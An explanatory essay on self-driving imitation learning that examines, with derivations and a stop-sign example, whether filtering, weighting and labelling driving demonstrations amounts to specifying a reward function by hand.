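# Curated driving demonstrations and hand-specified values in imitation learning

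## Imitation, reward functions and the case against curated driving data

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by copying recordings of people doing it. It is the usual way to build a self-driving system that turns camera images directly into a path for the car. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) calls it the standard approach, and *DriveZero* (2026), a paper about doing without human demonstrations, describes most existing systems as imitators of human driving logs. ALVINN was already mapping camera images directly to steering in the late 1980s, and NVIDIA's PilotNet did the same in 2016, according to *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026).

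Imitation learning is attractive partly because nobody has to write down what good driving is. But developers pick the drivers, discard some clips, give others more weight in training and attach descriptions to them. Critics argue that these choices amount to a reward function written by engineers, and that imitation has therefore lost this advantage.

### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

At a stop sign with an empty cross street, drivers sometimes stop completely at the line and sometimes roll through at walking pace. The law requires a complete stop, and Tesla and American regulators have already had to settle whether Tesla's cars may roll through.

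A *policy* is the learned rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. At this stop sign, the policy is a single number, the probability of a full stop. A *demonstration* is a recording of a stretch of human driving that includes what the car sensed (mostly video, plus its own speed and position) and what the driver did.

*Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the actions in the demonstrations. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, lay out the procedure: collect the recordings, choose a model, choose a loss that measures the gap between the model's action and the driver's, and minimise that loss. With situations $s$, actions $a$ and policy $\pi$, a common loss is

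$$L = -\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Suppose the recordings hold 100 approaches to stop signs, 40 with a full stop and 60 with a roll. The policy with the lowest loss stops fully 40 per cent of the time, matching the recorded drivers whether or not that mix is desirable. A loss that measures error in metres instead pulls the model towards the average of the recorded paths. At a fork in the road, that average runs between the lanes, as KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) points out.

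A *reward function* scores situations and actions. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define it over a situation, an action and the situation that follows. The rewards along one drive add up to the *return*, and a policy is as good as the return it earns on average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big].$$

*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to make this average as large as possible.

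Reward functions for driving can be very short. The one in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) gives +1 when a car gets within two metres of its goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. For the stop sign, an engineer might subtract one point for each second of delay and five points for crossing the line without stopping. If a full stop adds three seconds of delay and a roll adds none, the best policy stops every time, since it loses three points instead of five. If the penalty for rolling is only two points, the best policy rolls every time. Neither policy reproduces the 40–60 mix, and the engineer's choice of penalty determines which one is best.

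### Why imitation appealed

The hard part of designing a reward function for driving is setting the penalties. Knox and colleagues list what a score for driving might have to cover: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and the effects on pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. A designer must measure each of these and combine them into a single number. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and residents all have a stake in that number, and the weight each group deserves may vary with the region and its driving culture. Knox and colleagues found no rigorous method for telling whether one such score serves these people better than another.

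A reward should measure outcomes, but 13 of the 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving that Knox and colleagues reviewed rewarded rules of thumb, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or staying out of other lanes. These shortcuts cause problems. For example, a penalty on lane changes also discourages the car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

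Human drivers routinely make these trade-offs without writing down rules for them. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI software, gave the examples in October 2025 of deciding whether to drive around a puddle and whether to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes his claim that from human data "the robots learn values that are aligned with what humans value". On this account, nobody has to specify by hand how to weigh avoiding a puddle against entering the oncoming lane.

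Gammelli and colleagues also argue that imitation bypasses the need for a reward function because it assumes that the expert supplies good behaviour. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's engineers describe imitation slightly differently, as a proxy for optimising the internal reward function that motivated the driver.

Either way, the learned policy depends heavily on whose driving it learns from. *DriveZero* stresses that the quality and coverage of the logs limit what a policy can learn from them, and Gammelli and colleagues list "Who is the expert?" among their questions for anyone designing an imitation system.

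### Where curation enters

Tesla trains on a selection of its customers' driving. According to Teslarati, Elluswamy said the fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, and data pipelines select the most valuable samples. *Curation* is any choice of which demonstrations to train on, how often, and under what description. The *base distribution* is the spread of human behaviour before anyone makes such a choice. In the stop sign example, it is 40 full stops to 60 rolling stops. Engineers can depart from it by filtering, weighting or labelling the demonstrations.

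A *filter* keeps some demonstrations and drops the rest. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* uses Waymo recordings, which show both the recording car and the traffic around it. The paper clones only the recording car, because an expert drove it and there was no guarantee of how well the other drivers drove. In the stop sign example, a filter that drops every rolling stop keeps 40 of the 100 approaches, a *kept fraction* ($q$) of 0.4, and a policy cloned from those 40 always stops.

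A *weight* makes a demonstration count more or less in training. Sudhakar and colleagues, at Qualcomm, wanted a model that brakes in time and sets off again afterwards, but most frames in a driving log show a car cruising in its lane. So they wrote tests on the driver's recorded motion. A clip passes if the driver brakes harder than 1.5 m/s² for at least half a second, brakes harder than 3 m/s² at any instant, or slows by more than 30 per cent. Similar tests pick out strong acceleration and starts from rest. Clips that pass get a weight above 1, larger for rarer events and never more than 15. They then rescale the weights to average 1. In the stop-sign example, a weight of 3 on every full stop makes the 40 full stops count as 120 against the 60 rolling stops, so the cloned policy stops fully two times in three.

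The Qualcomm tests also affect how driving at stop signs is weighted, though their stated purpose does not suggest this. Only a car moving slower than 1 m/s can pass the test for a launch from rest, so a driver who rolls through a stop sign at 2 m/s cannot earn the weight that a driver who halts can.

Filters and weights share one formula,

$$L_w = -\sum_i w_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i),$$

in which a filter is the case where every $w_i$ is 0 or 1. A *label* works by another route. Engineers keep all the data, feed a description of each clip to the policy along with the camera images, and at run time supply the description they want, so that the policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, \text{label})$. With "full stop" and "roll" written on the 100 approaches, one trained policy will do either on request.

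*StyleDrive* (2025) labels clips of real driving as aggressive, normal or conservative, using written rules and a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and answers in text. A clip is labelled aggressive if either method classifies it that way, conservative only if both do, and normal otherwise. People review the edge cases. *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared these labels with the recorded motion and found that the car was moving slower than 2 m/s in 77.5 per cent of the "conservative" scenes. The label therefore mostly marks scenes in which the car is stationary or barely moving, which reveal little about how cautious the driver was.

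The same score can be used to filter, weight and tag demonstrations. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) scored 5,000 human demonstrations for robot arms by a written formula for progress towards the goal (they tried two such formulas). They used the scores to keep the better half of the data, to set weights that rose with progress up to a cap of 2, and to assign quality tags from 1 to 5, with tag 5 requested at run time. In driving, *CARE-Drive* (2026) takes its weights from a benchmark's official reward. After the first pass through the data, it counts a scene double if the human's trajectory outscores the model's by more than 0.01. The Waymo example has no written score, but the choice of driver still ranks one source of data above another.

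*Alpamayo-R1*, the paper that introduced NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, a driving model with public weights, reports 80,000 hours of training and evaluation data from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries, or about nine years of continuous driving. KE:SAI calls these hours curated and thinks NVIDIA likely selected them from more than a million, which would mean it kept less than 8 per cent. This is an outside estimate, and NVIDIA has not released the training recipe. For the successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists roughly 115,000 hours of training data.

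NVIDIA has described a smaller, second round of curation in much more detail. The company built a set of 700,000 video segments to teach the model to give reasons for its driving. It used written rules to find clips in which the driver makes a definite decision, such as slowing for the car ahead or stopping for a traffic sign, and balanced the number of clips per scenario. Human annotators label roughly a tenth of the set. They first remove clips that show illegal or unsafe driving, then choose the driver's decision in each remaining clip from a fixed list. An annotator who applied the first step strictly would discard every rolling stop. After the imitation stages, NVIDIA still uses reinforcement learning, and part of the reward is a written formula that penalises distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration).

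### The argument, premise by premise

One engineer deletes the 60 rolling stops from the stop-sign demonstrations and trains a car to imitate the rest. Another trains a car by reinforcement learning, with a five-point penalty for rolling through the sign. Both cars now stop every time, and in both cases an engineer decided that they should. The case against curated imitation generalises from pairs like this one.

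The case against curated driving data includes the technical claim that a curated dataset carries an *implicit reward*, the reward function that would push a policy away from the base distribution in the same way the curation does. Work on other kinds of model lends this some support. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that cloning curated data maximises a lower bound on a reinforcement learning objective. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats dropping bad examples from a language model's training data as a form of reward-weighted training, with ordinary fine-tuning as the case where every reward is +1.

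The full argument has four premises.

1. **Curation reshapes the data by a score that engineers choose.** This fails where the selection takes no account of how people drove, as when engineers discard clips from a broken camera.
2. **Training on the reshaped data optimises that score as a reward.** This fails if cloning the selected drivers gives a different policy from the one that would earn the highest score.
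3. **The score expresses values specified by hand.** This fails if the score tracks something other than good driving, such as the rarity of a manoeuvre, or if the values still come from the drivers and the engineers only choose among them.
4. **Imitation's advantage was that nobody had to specify values.** This fails if the advantage was one of degree, with fewer values to specify, or if it lay somewhere else, for instance in keeping the car close to the way people actually drive.

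The conclusion is that curated imitation has lost its advantage over reward design.

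## How filters, weights and labels act as a reward function

According to premise 2, training on curated demonstrations optimises the engineers' score as a reward. This holds mathematically, in a slightly different form for each curation method. Cloning filtered data maximises a lower bound on the expected score. Weights and yes-or-no labels correspond exactly to a reward, provided the policy is also penalised for departing from human driving.

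### Filtering and expected reward

Give each demonstration a reward of 1 if the filter keeps it and 0 if the filter drops it. Let $\tau$ stand for a whole demonstration, with all its situations and actions, and $R(\tau)$ for its reward. Let $p_0(\tau)$ be the probability of that stretch of driving under the base distribution and $p_\pi(\tau)$ its probability when the policy $\pi$ drives. The policy's expected reward is the share of its own driving that would pass the filter:

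$$J(\pi) = \sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\, R(\tau).$$

The recordings come from people, though, and not from the policy. Qin and Springenberg get around this with importance weights, which means multiplying and dividing by $p_0$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_0}\left[\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)}\, R(\tau)\right].$$

The average now runs over human recordings, and the ratio corrects for how much more or less often the policy would drive that way than people do. This works only if people at least occasionally do everything the policy might do. For example, if nobody in the recordings ever stopped fully, a filter would have no full stops to keep.

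The next step replaces the ratio by its logarithm. For any positive number $x$, $x \geq 1 + \ln x$, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm (the same one as in the cloning loss). The two sides are equal only at $x = 1$. Putting the ratio in place of $x$ gives

$$J(\pi) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_0}\big[R(\tau) \ln p_\pi(\tau)\big] + C,$$

where $C$ collects the terms that do not depend on the policy. The step needs rewards that are never negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.

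With rewards of 1 and 0, the dropped demonstrations vanish from the average, which becomes

$$q \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{kept}}\big[\ln p_\pi(\tau)\big],$$

with $q$ the kept fraction. The probability of a whole demonstration is a product. Some of its factors describe how the road and the other cars respond, which the policy's parameters do not affect, and the rest are the policy's own probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the only part that training can change is the sum of $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ over the kept demonstrations. That is the behaviour cloning loss with its sign reversed. Cloning filtered data therefore maximises a lower bound on the expected reward.

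In the stop-sign example with 40 full stops and 60 rolls, let $p$ be the policy's probability of making a full stop. A filter that keeps only full stops makes the expected reward equal to $p$, and the lower bound is $0.4\,(1 + \ln(p/0.4))$. At $p = 0.4$, where the policy matches the drivers, both equal 0.4. The bound is 0.56 at $p = 0.6$ and 0.77 at $p = 1$. Because the bound never exceeds the expected reward, a policy that raises the bound above 0.4 must also raise the expected reward above 0.4. The bound loosens as the policy moves away from the drivers' behavior, but here both are highest at $p = 1$, when the policy always makes a full stop.

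The same derivation covers quality scores with several grades. Let $S(\tau)$ be a score with cut-offs $c_1 < c_2 < \dots$, and give each demonstration one point for every cut-off it exceeds. If each demonstration appears in the training data once per point, cloning maximises a lower bound on the expected number of points. For the stop sign, an engineer could set one cut-off at walking pace and another at standstill. A full stop would then count twice, a slow roll once and a fast roll not at all.

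Qin and Springenberg tried this on recordings of simulated robots with known rewards. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, a policy cloned from everything scored 18.1. Further training on the best tenth raised the score to 79.0, and repeating the best recordings according to three cut-offs raised it to 84.9. On a running robot, the filter did not help (36.6 before, 35.1 after), and repeating recordings according to the cut-offs raised the score only to 39.3. So the bound can be a good guide to the reward, but how useful it is varies a lot with the data.

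The idea is much older than its use on language models. Qin and Springenberg trace the bound to *reward-weighted regression*, in which a learner imitates its own past attempts, each weighted by its reward. They credit Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton (1997), Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal (2007), and Jens Kober and Peters (2008), who applied it to teaching robots movements. Gammelli and colleagues now teach filtering, weighting and conditioning together as "reinforcement learning via supervised learning". Their simplest method ranks the demonstrations by return, keeps the top few per cent and trains a policy to imitate them.

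### Weights as exponentiated rewards

To match cloning from weighted data exactly, the objective needs a second term, besides the reward, that holds the policy close to human driving. The lower bound suggests that a weight of 3 on full stops is a reward of 3. But a policy that maximised only that reward would stop every time, whereas the policy cloned from the weighted data stops two times in three.

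The KL divergence supplies that term. In a given situation $s$, the divergence of the policy from the base distribution $\pi_0$ is

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a policy earns a reward $r(s,a)$ for each action but pays a price $\beta$ for each unit of divergence:

$$F(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) \;-\; \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

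Developers of chatbots commonly use this objective, so that a model chases the reward without losing the fluency it had before. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, work out which policy is best under it. The trick is to define a new distribution,

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\,r(s,a)/\beta},$$

where $Z(s)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the objective gives

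$$F(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(s) - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The policy affects only the last term, which is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best policy is the human distribution with each action's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same algebra to whole sequences instead of single actions.

Now consider cloning with weights. If action $a$ in situation $s$ carries the weight $w(s,a)$, the average loss is

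$$-\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, w(s,a) \ln \pi(a \mid s),$$

and the policy that minimises it is proportional to $\pi_0 \times w$. The two policies coincide when $w = e^{r/\beta}$, or

$$r(s,a) = \beta \ln w(s,a).$$

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, proves that when a model is too limited to reach $\pi^*$ exactly, cloning with these weights still finds the closest approximation available to it, measured by the divergence of $\pi^*$ from the model. Fan notes that the match applies to the target, which practical reinforcement learning algorithms only approximate. In experiments on Qwen3 language models, methods that used equally fine-grained rewards made nearly identical updates when the starting model covered the relevant answers well, but their updates differed when coverage was poor.

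A weight of 1 thus gives a reward of zero, a weight above 1 gives a bonus and a weight below 1 gives a penalty. Multiplying every weight by the same number only adds the same constant to every reward, so Qualcomm's rescaling of its weights to average 1 has no effect. Its cap of 15, however, limits the bonus for any manoeuvre, compared with ordinary cruising, to $\beta \ln 15$, or about $2.7\beta$.

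The constant can also differ between situations, because $Z(s)$ rescales the probabilities separately in each one. If an engineer triples the weight of every stop-sign approach, including both full stops and rolling stops, the ideal policy at stop signs doesn't change. The extra weight may still help a model of limited size learn that policy accurately, but it doesn't reward stopping, because only differences in weight between actions in the same situation can favor one action over another.

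The penalty $\beta$ for departing from human driving appears nowhere in the data. Engineers who choose a weight set only the ratio $r/\beta$, so the implicit reward is always measured in units of $\beta$. Scaling the reward and the penalty by the same factor leaves the weights, and so the car's driving, unchanged.

Korbak and his co-authors conclude from this algebra that the objective is a Bayesian update, with the base distribution as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and that calling it reinforcement learning adds little. They point out that maximising reward without the divergence term makes language models degenerate, while methods that match a target distribution work well without any reinforcement learning. This complicates the critics' argument, because the equation that makes curated imitation a kind of reward training also makes this kind of reward training the imitation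 of a reweighted human population. Premise 2 therefore holds only if the reward is combined with a penalty for diverging from human driving.

### How large a reward the stop sign needs

The mix of 40 full stops to 60 rolls was chosen for easy arithmetic, and real drivers may stop far less often. If only 0.5 per cent of them stop fully, 200 approaches would include one full stop and 199 rolls. For the policy to stop half the time, that one stop needs a weight of 199, so that it counts as much as all the rolls together. The matching reward gap between stopping and rolling is $\beta \ln 199$, or about $5.3\beta$.

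Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general formula. If a share $A$ of the base distribution has the wanted property and the engineer wants that share to become $\mu$, the reward gap must be

$$\Delta r = \beta \left[\ln \frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \ln \frac{1-A}{A}\right].$$

One term depends only on the target and the other only on the drivers. A target of 95 per cent multiplies the required weight by 19, because odds of 95 to 5 are 19 to 1. The weight becomes $19 \times 199 = 3{,}781$ and the reward gap becomes about $8.2\beta$.

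| Share of full stops wanted | Weight and reward gap if 40% of drivers stop | Weight and reward gap if 0.5% of drivers stop |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 (0.4β) | 199 (5.3β) |
| 95% | 28.5 (3.3β) | 3,781 (8.2β) |
| 99% | 148.5 (5.0β) | 19,701 (9.9β) |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

Because reward grows with the logarithm of the weight, even enormous weights correspond to moderate rewards. Raising the frequency of the wanted behaviour from 95 to 99 per cent takes more than five times the weight but only $1.7\beta$ more reward. A cautious cap on weights is a severe limit where the wanted behaviour is rare. With Qualcomm's maximum weight of 15, if the population stops 0.5 per cent of the time, the resulting policy would stop 7 per cent of the time.

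The hand-written reward for the same stop sign helps make $\beta$ concrete. That reward deducted one point per second of delay and five points for rolling, so a full stop that took three seconds scored two points more than rolling. An ordinary reinforcement learner would make a full stop every time, however small the advantage. If the learner is also penalized for departing from human driving, the same two points raise the share of full stops from 0.5 per cent to 50 per cent when $\beta$ is about 0.38, and to 95 per cent when $\beta$ is about 0.24.

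A strict filter is the extreme case because it gives rolls a weight of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the reward gap between stopping and rolling becomes infinite. Dymetman proves that the best policy for a reward of 1 or 0 approaches the filtered base distribution as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. The filtered distribution preserves the relative frequencies of the demonstrations that pass the filter, so if twice as many brake early as brake late, the policy also brakes early twice as often as late. Of all the policies that always stop, this one is the closest to the original drivers. Its divergence from them is finite and equals $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the fraction of demonstrations the filter keeps. The divergence is 0.9 when the filter keeps 40 per cent of the demonstrations and 5.3 when it keeps 0.5 per cent.

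When $\beta$ is above zero, no finite reward exactly reproduces a strict filter. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, equally likely at the start, of which the demonstrations contain only the third. Plain cloning gives the third answer a probability of 1. A reward of at most $R$ with a divergence penalty gives it at most $e^{R/\beta}/(2 + e^{R/\beta})$, so the other two keep some probability. At the stop sign, the hand-written reward is higher for rolling through when a full stop would delay the car by more than five seconds. The filter discards a roll regardless of what the driver gained by it.

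### Labels as conditioning

An engineer who labels demonstrations keeps all of them and asks for the "good" kind at run time. Bayes' rule gives the resulting policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s, \text{good}) = \pi_0(a \mid s) \cdot \frac{p(\text{good} \mid s, a)}{p(\text{good} \mid s)}.$$

Here $p(\text{good} \mid s, a)$ is the probability that a demonstration of action $a$ in situation $s$ carries the label. The denominator is the same for every action in the situation, so it only rescales. What remains is the base distribution times a factor, as with weights, and the factor corresponds to a reward of

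$$r(s,a) = \ln p(\text{good} \mid s, a),$$

with $\beta$ set to 1. If annotators mark every full stop as good and no roll, the reward for rolling is minus infinity and the label does the same job as the strict filter.

Annotators are rarely that consistent. If they label 90 per cent of full stops and 10 per cent of rolls "good", the reward gap is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Asking for "good" then raises the share of full stops to 86 per cent in the 40–60 population, but to only 4 per cent in the 0.5-per-cent population. Disagreement among annotators shrinks the implicit reward gap, even if they would all say that a full stop is better.

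Engineers can enlarge the reward again without retraining. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, train one network with the label hidden on a tenth of the examples, so that it learns both the base policy and the labelled one. At run time they exaggerate the difference between the two by a factor $g$, a technique known as guidance. In the ideal case this gives

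$$\pi_g(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a \mid s)\; p(\text{good} \mid s, a)^{\,g},$$

which multiplies the reward by $g$. With the inconsistent annotators above, $g = 2$ lifts the 0.5-per-cent population to 29 per cent full stops and $g = 3$ lifts it to 79 per cent. Frans and colleagues also prove that the guided policy earns at least as much as the base policy whenever the chance of the "good" label rises with the action's *advantage*, meaning how much more return the action brings than the base policy averages in that situation. On simulated robot tasks, performance rose with $g$ up to a point and then fell apart.

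*Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (Zhou and Levine, 2026) examines this equation's two practical weaknesses. One is that conditioning a policy on a numeric label makes it match the score rather than maximise it. A policy conditioned on a score of 7 avoids actions that score 9 as much as those that score 5. Conditioning on the top grade of a scale, as Yan and colleagues did, avoids this problem because there is no higher grade.

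The other weakness is that the label often has little effect on what a trained network does. Across 20 simulated tasks, Zhou and Levine found that changing the requested score from low to high moved the chosen action less than half as far as keeping the score fixed and redrawing the random noise from which the network generates actions. A network that ignores its label is only imitating, so the reward implied by Bayes' rule doesn't affect how the car drives. Their remedy includes training the network to predict only what the score changes, and guiding its choice of action by the difference between a high-score and a low-score request. In theory this restores a policy proportional to $\pi_0 e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the advantage.

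Some labels carry little reward even when a network uses them perfectly. If a label depends on the scene but not on the driver's action, then $p(\text{label} \mid s, a)$ equals $p(\text{label} \mid s)$, so the fraction in Bayes' rule is 1 and the policy doesn't change. The "conservative" label in *StyleDrive* may be close to this case, because it often marks a car that is barely moving.

### Recovering the reward from the data

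The equations also run backwards. Dividing the distribution after curation by the distribution before it leaves only the factor that the curation introduced:

$$r(s,a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(a \mid s)} + c(s),$$

where $c(s)$ is a constant for each situation. Suppose an auditor finds 0.5 per cent full stops in the original recordings and 95 per cent in the training set. For full stops the ratio is $0.95/0.005 = 190$, with a logarithm of 5.2. For rolls it is $0.05/0.995$, or about one in twenty, with a logarithm of −3.0. The difference is 8.2, which is the reward gap that a weight of 3,781 implies. The auditor needs no access to the engineers' rules, and the method works just as well if the engineers never thought about stop signs at all.

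Counting is possible at a stop sign because there are only two actions. For video and continuous steering, a standard tool from *inverse reinforcement learning*, the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour, is a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart. If the classifier is as good as possible and gives an example the probability $D$ of coming from one dataset, then $D/(1-D)$ is the ratio of the example's frequency in that dataset to its frequency in the other (*f-IRL*, 2020). *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) uses such classifiers to recover a reward up to a constant. The analyst never has to model driving as a whole, and estimating a ratio is easier than estimating either distribution, according to *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (2021).

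For a single decision, such as the one at the line, the log ratio is the reward. Over a longer drive, it combines the reward for the current action with the future reward expected after it, so it behaves like the advantage in Zhou and Levine's formula.

The method requires the datasets from before and after curation, and outsiders seldom have the one from before. Given only a training set with 95 per cent full stops, an outsider cannot tell whether it is unfiltered data from careful drivers or data from careless drivers with a weight of 3,781 on every full stop. For the same reason, an outsider cannot work out what reward, if any, NVIDIA's selection of driving data added.

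### Two meanings of "implicit reward"

Even when nobody curates the data, imitation learning has another kind of implicit reward, the one that would explain the drivers' own behaviour. NVIDIA's engineers meant this kind when they described imitation as a proxy for the reward function inside the driver.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, recover it from ordinary fine-tuning of language models. They prove that cloning demonstrations is a special case of an inverse reinforcement learning method, so that a cloned policy already contains a reward. For each step,

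$$\ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V(s)$ measures how promising a situation is. The $V$ terms cancel along a sequence except at its ends, and adding them does not change which policy is best. The logarithm of the cloned policy can therefore serve as the reward. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contains the same result for policies that receive a bonus for staying random: $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ is a reward under which $\pi$ is the best policy.

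The recovered reward can show where a mistake occurs. Li, Vu and their co-authors took a correct solution to an overtime pay problem and changed the hourly rate's multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2. Their reward, which compares the finished model with a version saved halfway through training, dropped at the wrong digit and changed little elsewhere. Further training on this reward improved all four language models they tried.

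At the stop sign, the two kinds of reward simply add up. Taking logarithms of the weighted policy gives

$$\ln \pi_{\text{after}}(a \mid s) = \ln \pi_0(a \mid s) + \ln w(s,a) - \ln Z(s).$$

The first term on the right is the reward that explains the drivers' behaviour, and the second is the reward the engineers added, both in units of $\beta$. Drivers who stop fully 0.5 per cent of the time behave as if rolling were worth 5.3 more than stopping. A weight of 199 adds 5.3 in favour of stopping, which cancels that difference and makes the car equally likely to stop fully or roll. A weight of 3,781 adds 8.2, which leaves stopping ahead by 2.9.

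The case against curated data applies only to the part of the reward that engineers add through filters, weights and labels. Plain cloning of every recording also has an implicit reward, but no engineer wrote it, so it isn't evidence that imitation has become reward design. Papers that prove fine-tuning is reward learning, such as *Beyond Imitation*, therefore support the critics less than their titles suggest.

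The drivers' term is also much harder to interpret. Gammelli and colleagues call inverse reinforcement learning ill-posed because many rewards fit the same behaviour, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that data from a single environment only partly identify the reward. The number 5.3 would be the same whether drivers who roll through a stop sign value the seconds they save, judge the empty junction to be safe, or are not paying attention.

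## Where curated imitation differs from optimising a reward

Suppose one engineer deletes rolling stops from the demonstrations and another penalises them in a reward. Both cars then stop at every stop sign. The cars would behave differently if nobody had recorded the best action, or if its result depended partly on luck. Premise 2, that training on curated data optimises the engineers' score as a reward, then holds only in part or not at all.

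### Behaviour that nobody recorded

Under the hand-written reward for the stop sign, an ordinary full stop scores −3 for its three seconds of delay. Braking as hard as possible at the last moment, standing still for an instant and accelerating hard might add only a second and a half. That scores −1.5, so a reinforcement learner that tries it in simulation will adopt it. Curated imitation will not produce this manoeuvre unless some driver did it first, because the weights multiply the human probability of each action, and that probability is zero for an action no driver takes.

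Reinforcement learners do find such behaviour. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a driving policy at Waymo by reinforcement learning alone, with a reward based only on its distances to other vehicles and the edge of the road. The policy swerved and accelerated abruptly, and its commands differed markedly from those in the human recordings. A policy that is free to depart from the recordings could also drive better than anything in them.

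The derivation of the lower bound assumes this limit. For the last-moment stop, $p_0$ is zero, so the ratio $p_\pi/p_0$ is undefined. Qin and Springenberg therefore assume that the policy's *support*, everything it does with probability above zero, lies inside the support of the recorded behaviour. A cloned network can still leave that support by mistake, as when it averages two paths at a fork, but it doesn't leave because the new action scores higher.

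Within the human range, the bound loosens as the policy moves away from the drivers, because $1 + \ln x$ grows much more slowly than the ratio $x$ it replaces. A policy that always stops has an expected reward of 1. If 40 per cent of drivers stop fully, the ratio is 2.5, $1 + \ln x$ is 1.9, and the bound guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.77. If only 0.5 per cent of drivers stop fully, the ratio is 200, $1 + \ln x$ is 6.3, and the bound guarantees only 0.03.

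In the stop sign example, the same policy maximises both the bound and the reward, but Qin and Springenberg give an example where different policies do. A machine has two levers. The right one always gives a reward of 1, and the left one gives a reward of 1 half the time. The recordings come from someone who pulls levers at random. A filter that keeps only the rewarded pulls leaves two right pulls for every left pull, so the cloned policy pulls left a third of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6. Always pulling right would get a reward of 1, but the bound for that policy is minus infinity, because it gives zero probability to the left pulls in the kept data and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

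Their remedy is to keep changing the weights during training. Each kept demonstration is weighted by how likely the current policy is to produce it, divided by how likely the recorded people were to produce it. As the policy shifts to the right-hand lever, pulls of that lever count for more, until the policy never pulls the left one. On the same 1,000 curated solutions, a language model trained this way scored 66.7 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, against 56.7 per cent with plain cloning, a difference of three problems out of 30. The gain on simulated robots was slight.

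Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, find a related difference in the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy. They show that the cloning gradient equals a reinforcement learning gradient whose reward is 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else, divided by the policy's own probability of the demonstrated action. This division multiplies the reward for a recorded stop by 200 if the policy stops 0.5 per cent of the time, but only by 2 if it stops half the time. Cloning therefore gives the most weight to the recorded actions that are least likely under the policy, including any driver errors that the filter missed. Cancelling the division raised a small Qwen model's average score on mathematics tests by 15.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for ordinary cloning.

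### Weights on situations and weights on actions

Many curation rules select situations, such as night driving or busy junctions, regardless of what the driver did there. Such rules, like tripling the weight of every stop-sign approach, do not change the ideal policy in each situation.

Statisticians study this as *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. Plain cloning uses unweighted maximum likelihood. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with enough data, this method is as good as any other up to a constant factor, even if the model later faces a different mix of situations. The result assumes the model can represent the true answers. Weights can help when it can't.

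In that second case, a weight on situations can also change the car's behaviour. Suppose drivers stop fully at 90 per cent of busy crossings and 20 per cent of empty ones, and the recordings contain equal numbers of each. A model that can tell the crossings apart learns those two rates, whatever weight each kind of crossing gets. If the model is too crude to do so, it learns 55 per cent for both. Giving busy crossings a weight of 3 raises that figure to 72.5 per cent, so the car stops more often at empty crossings too.

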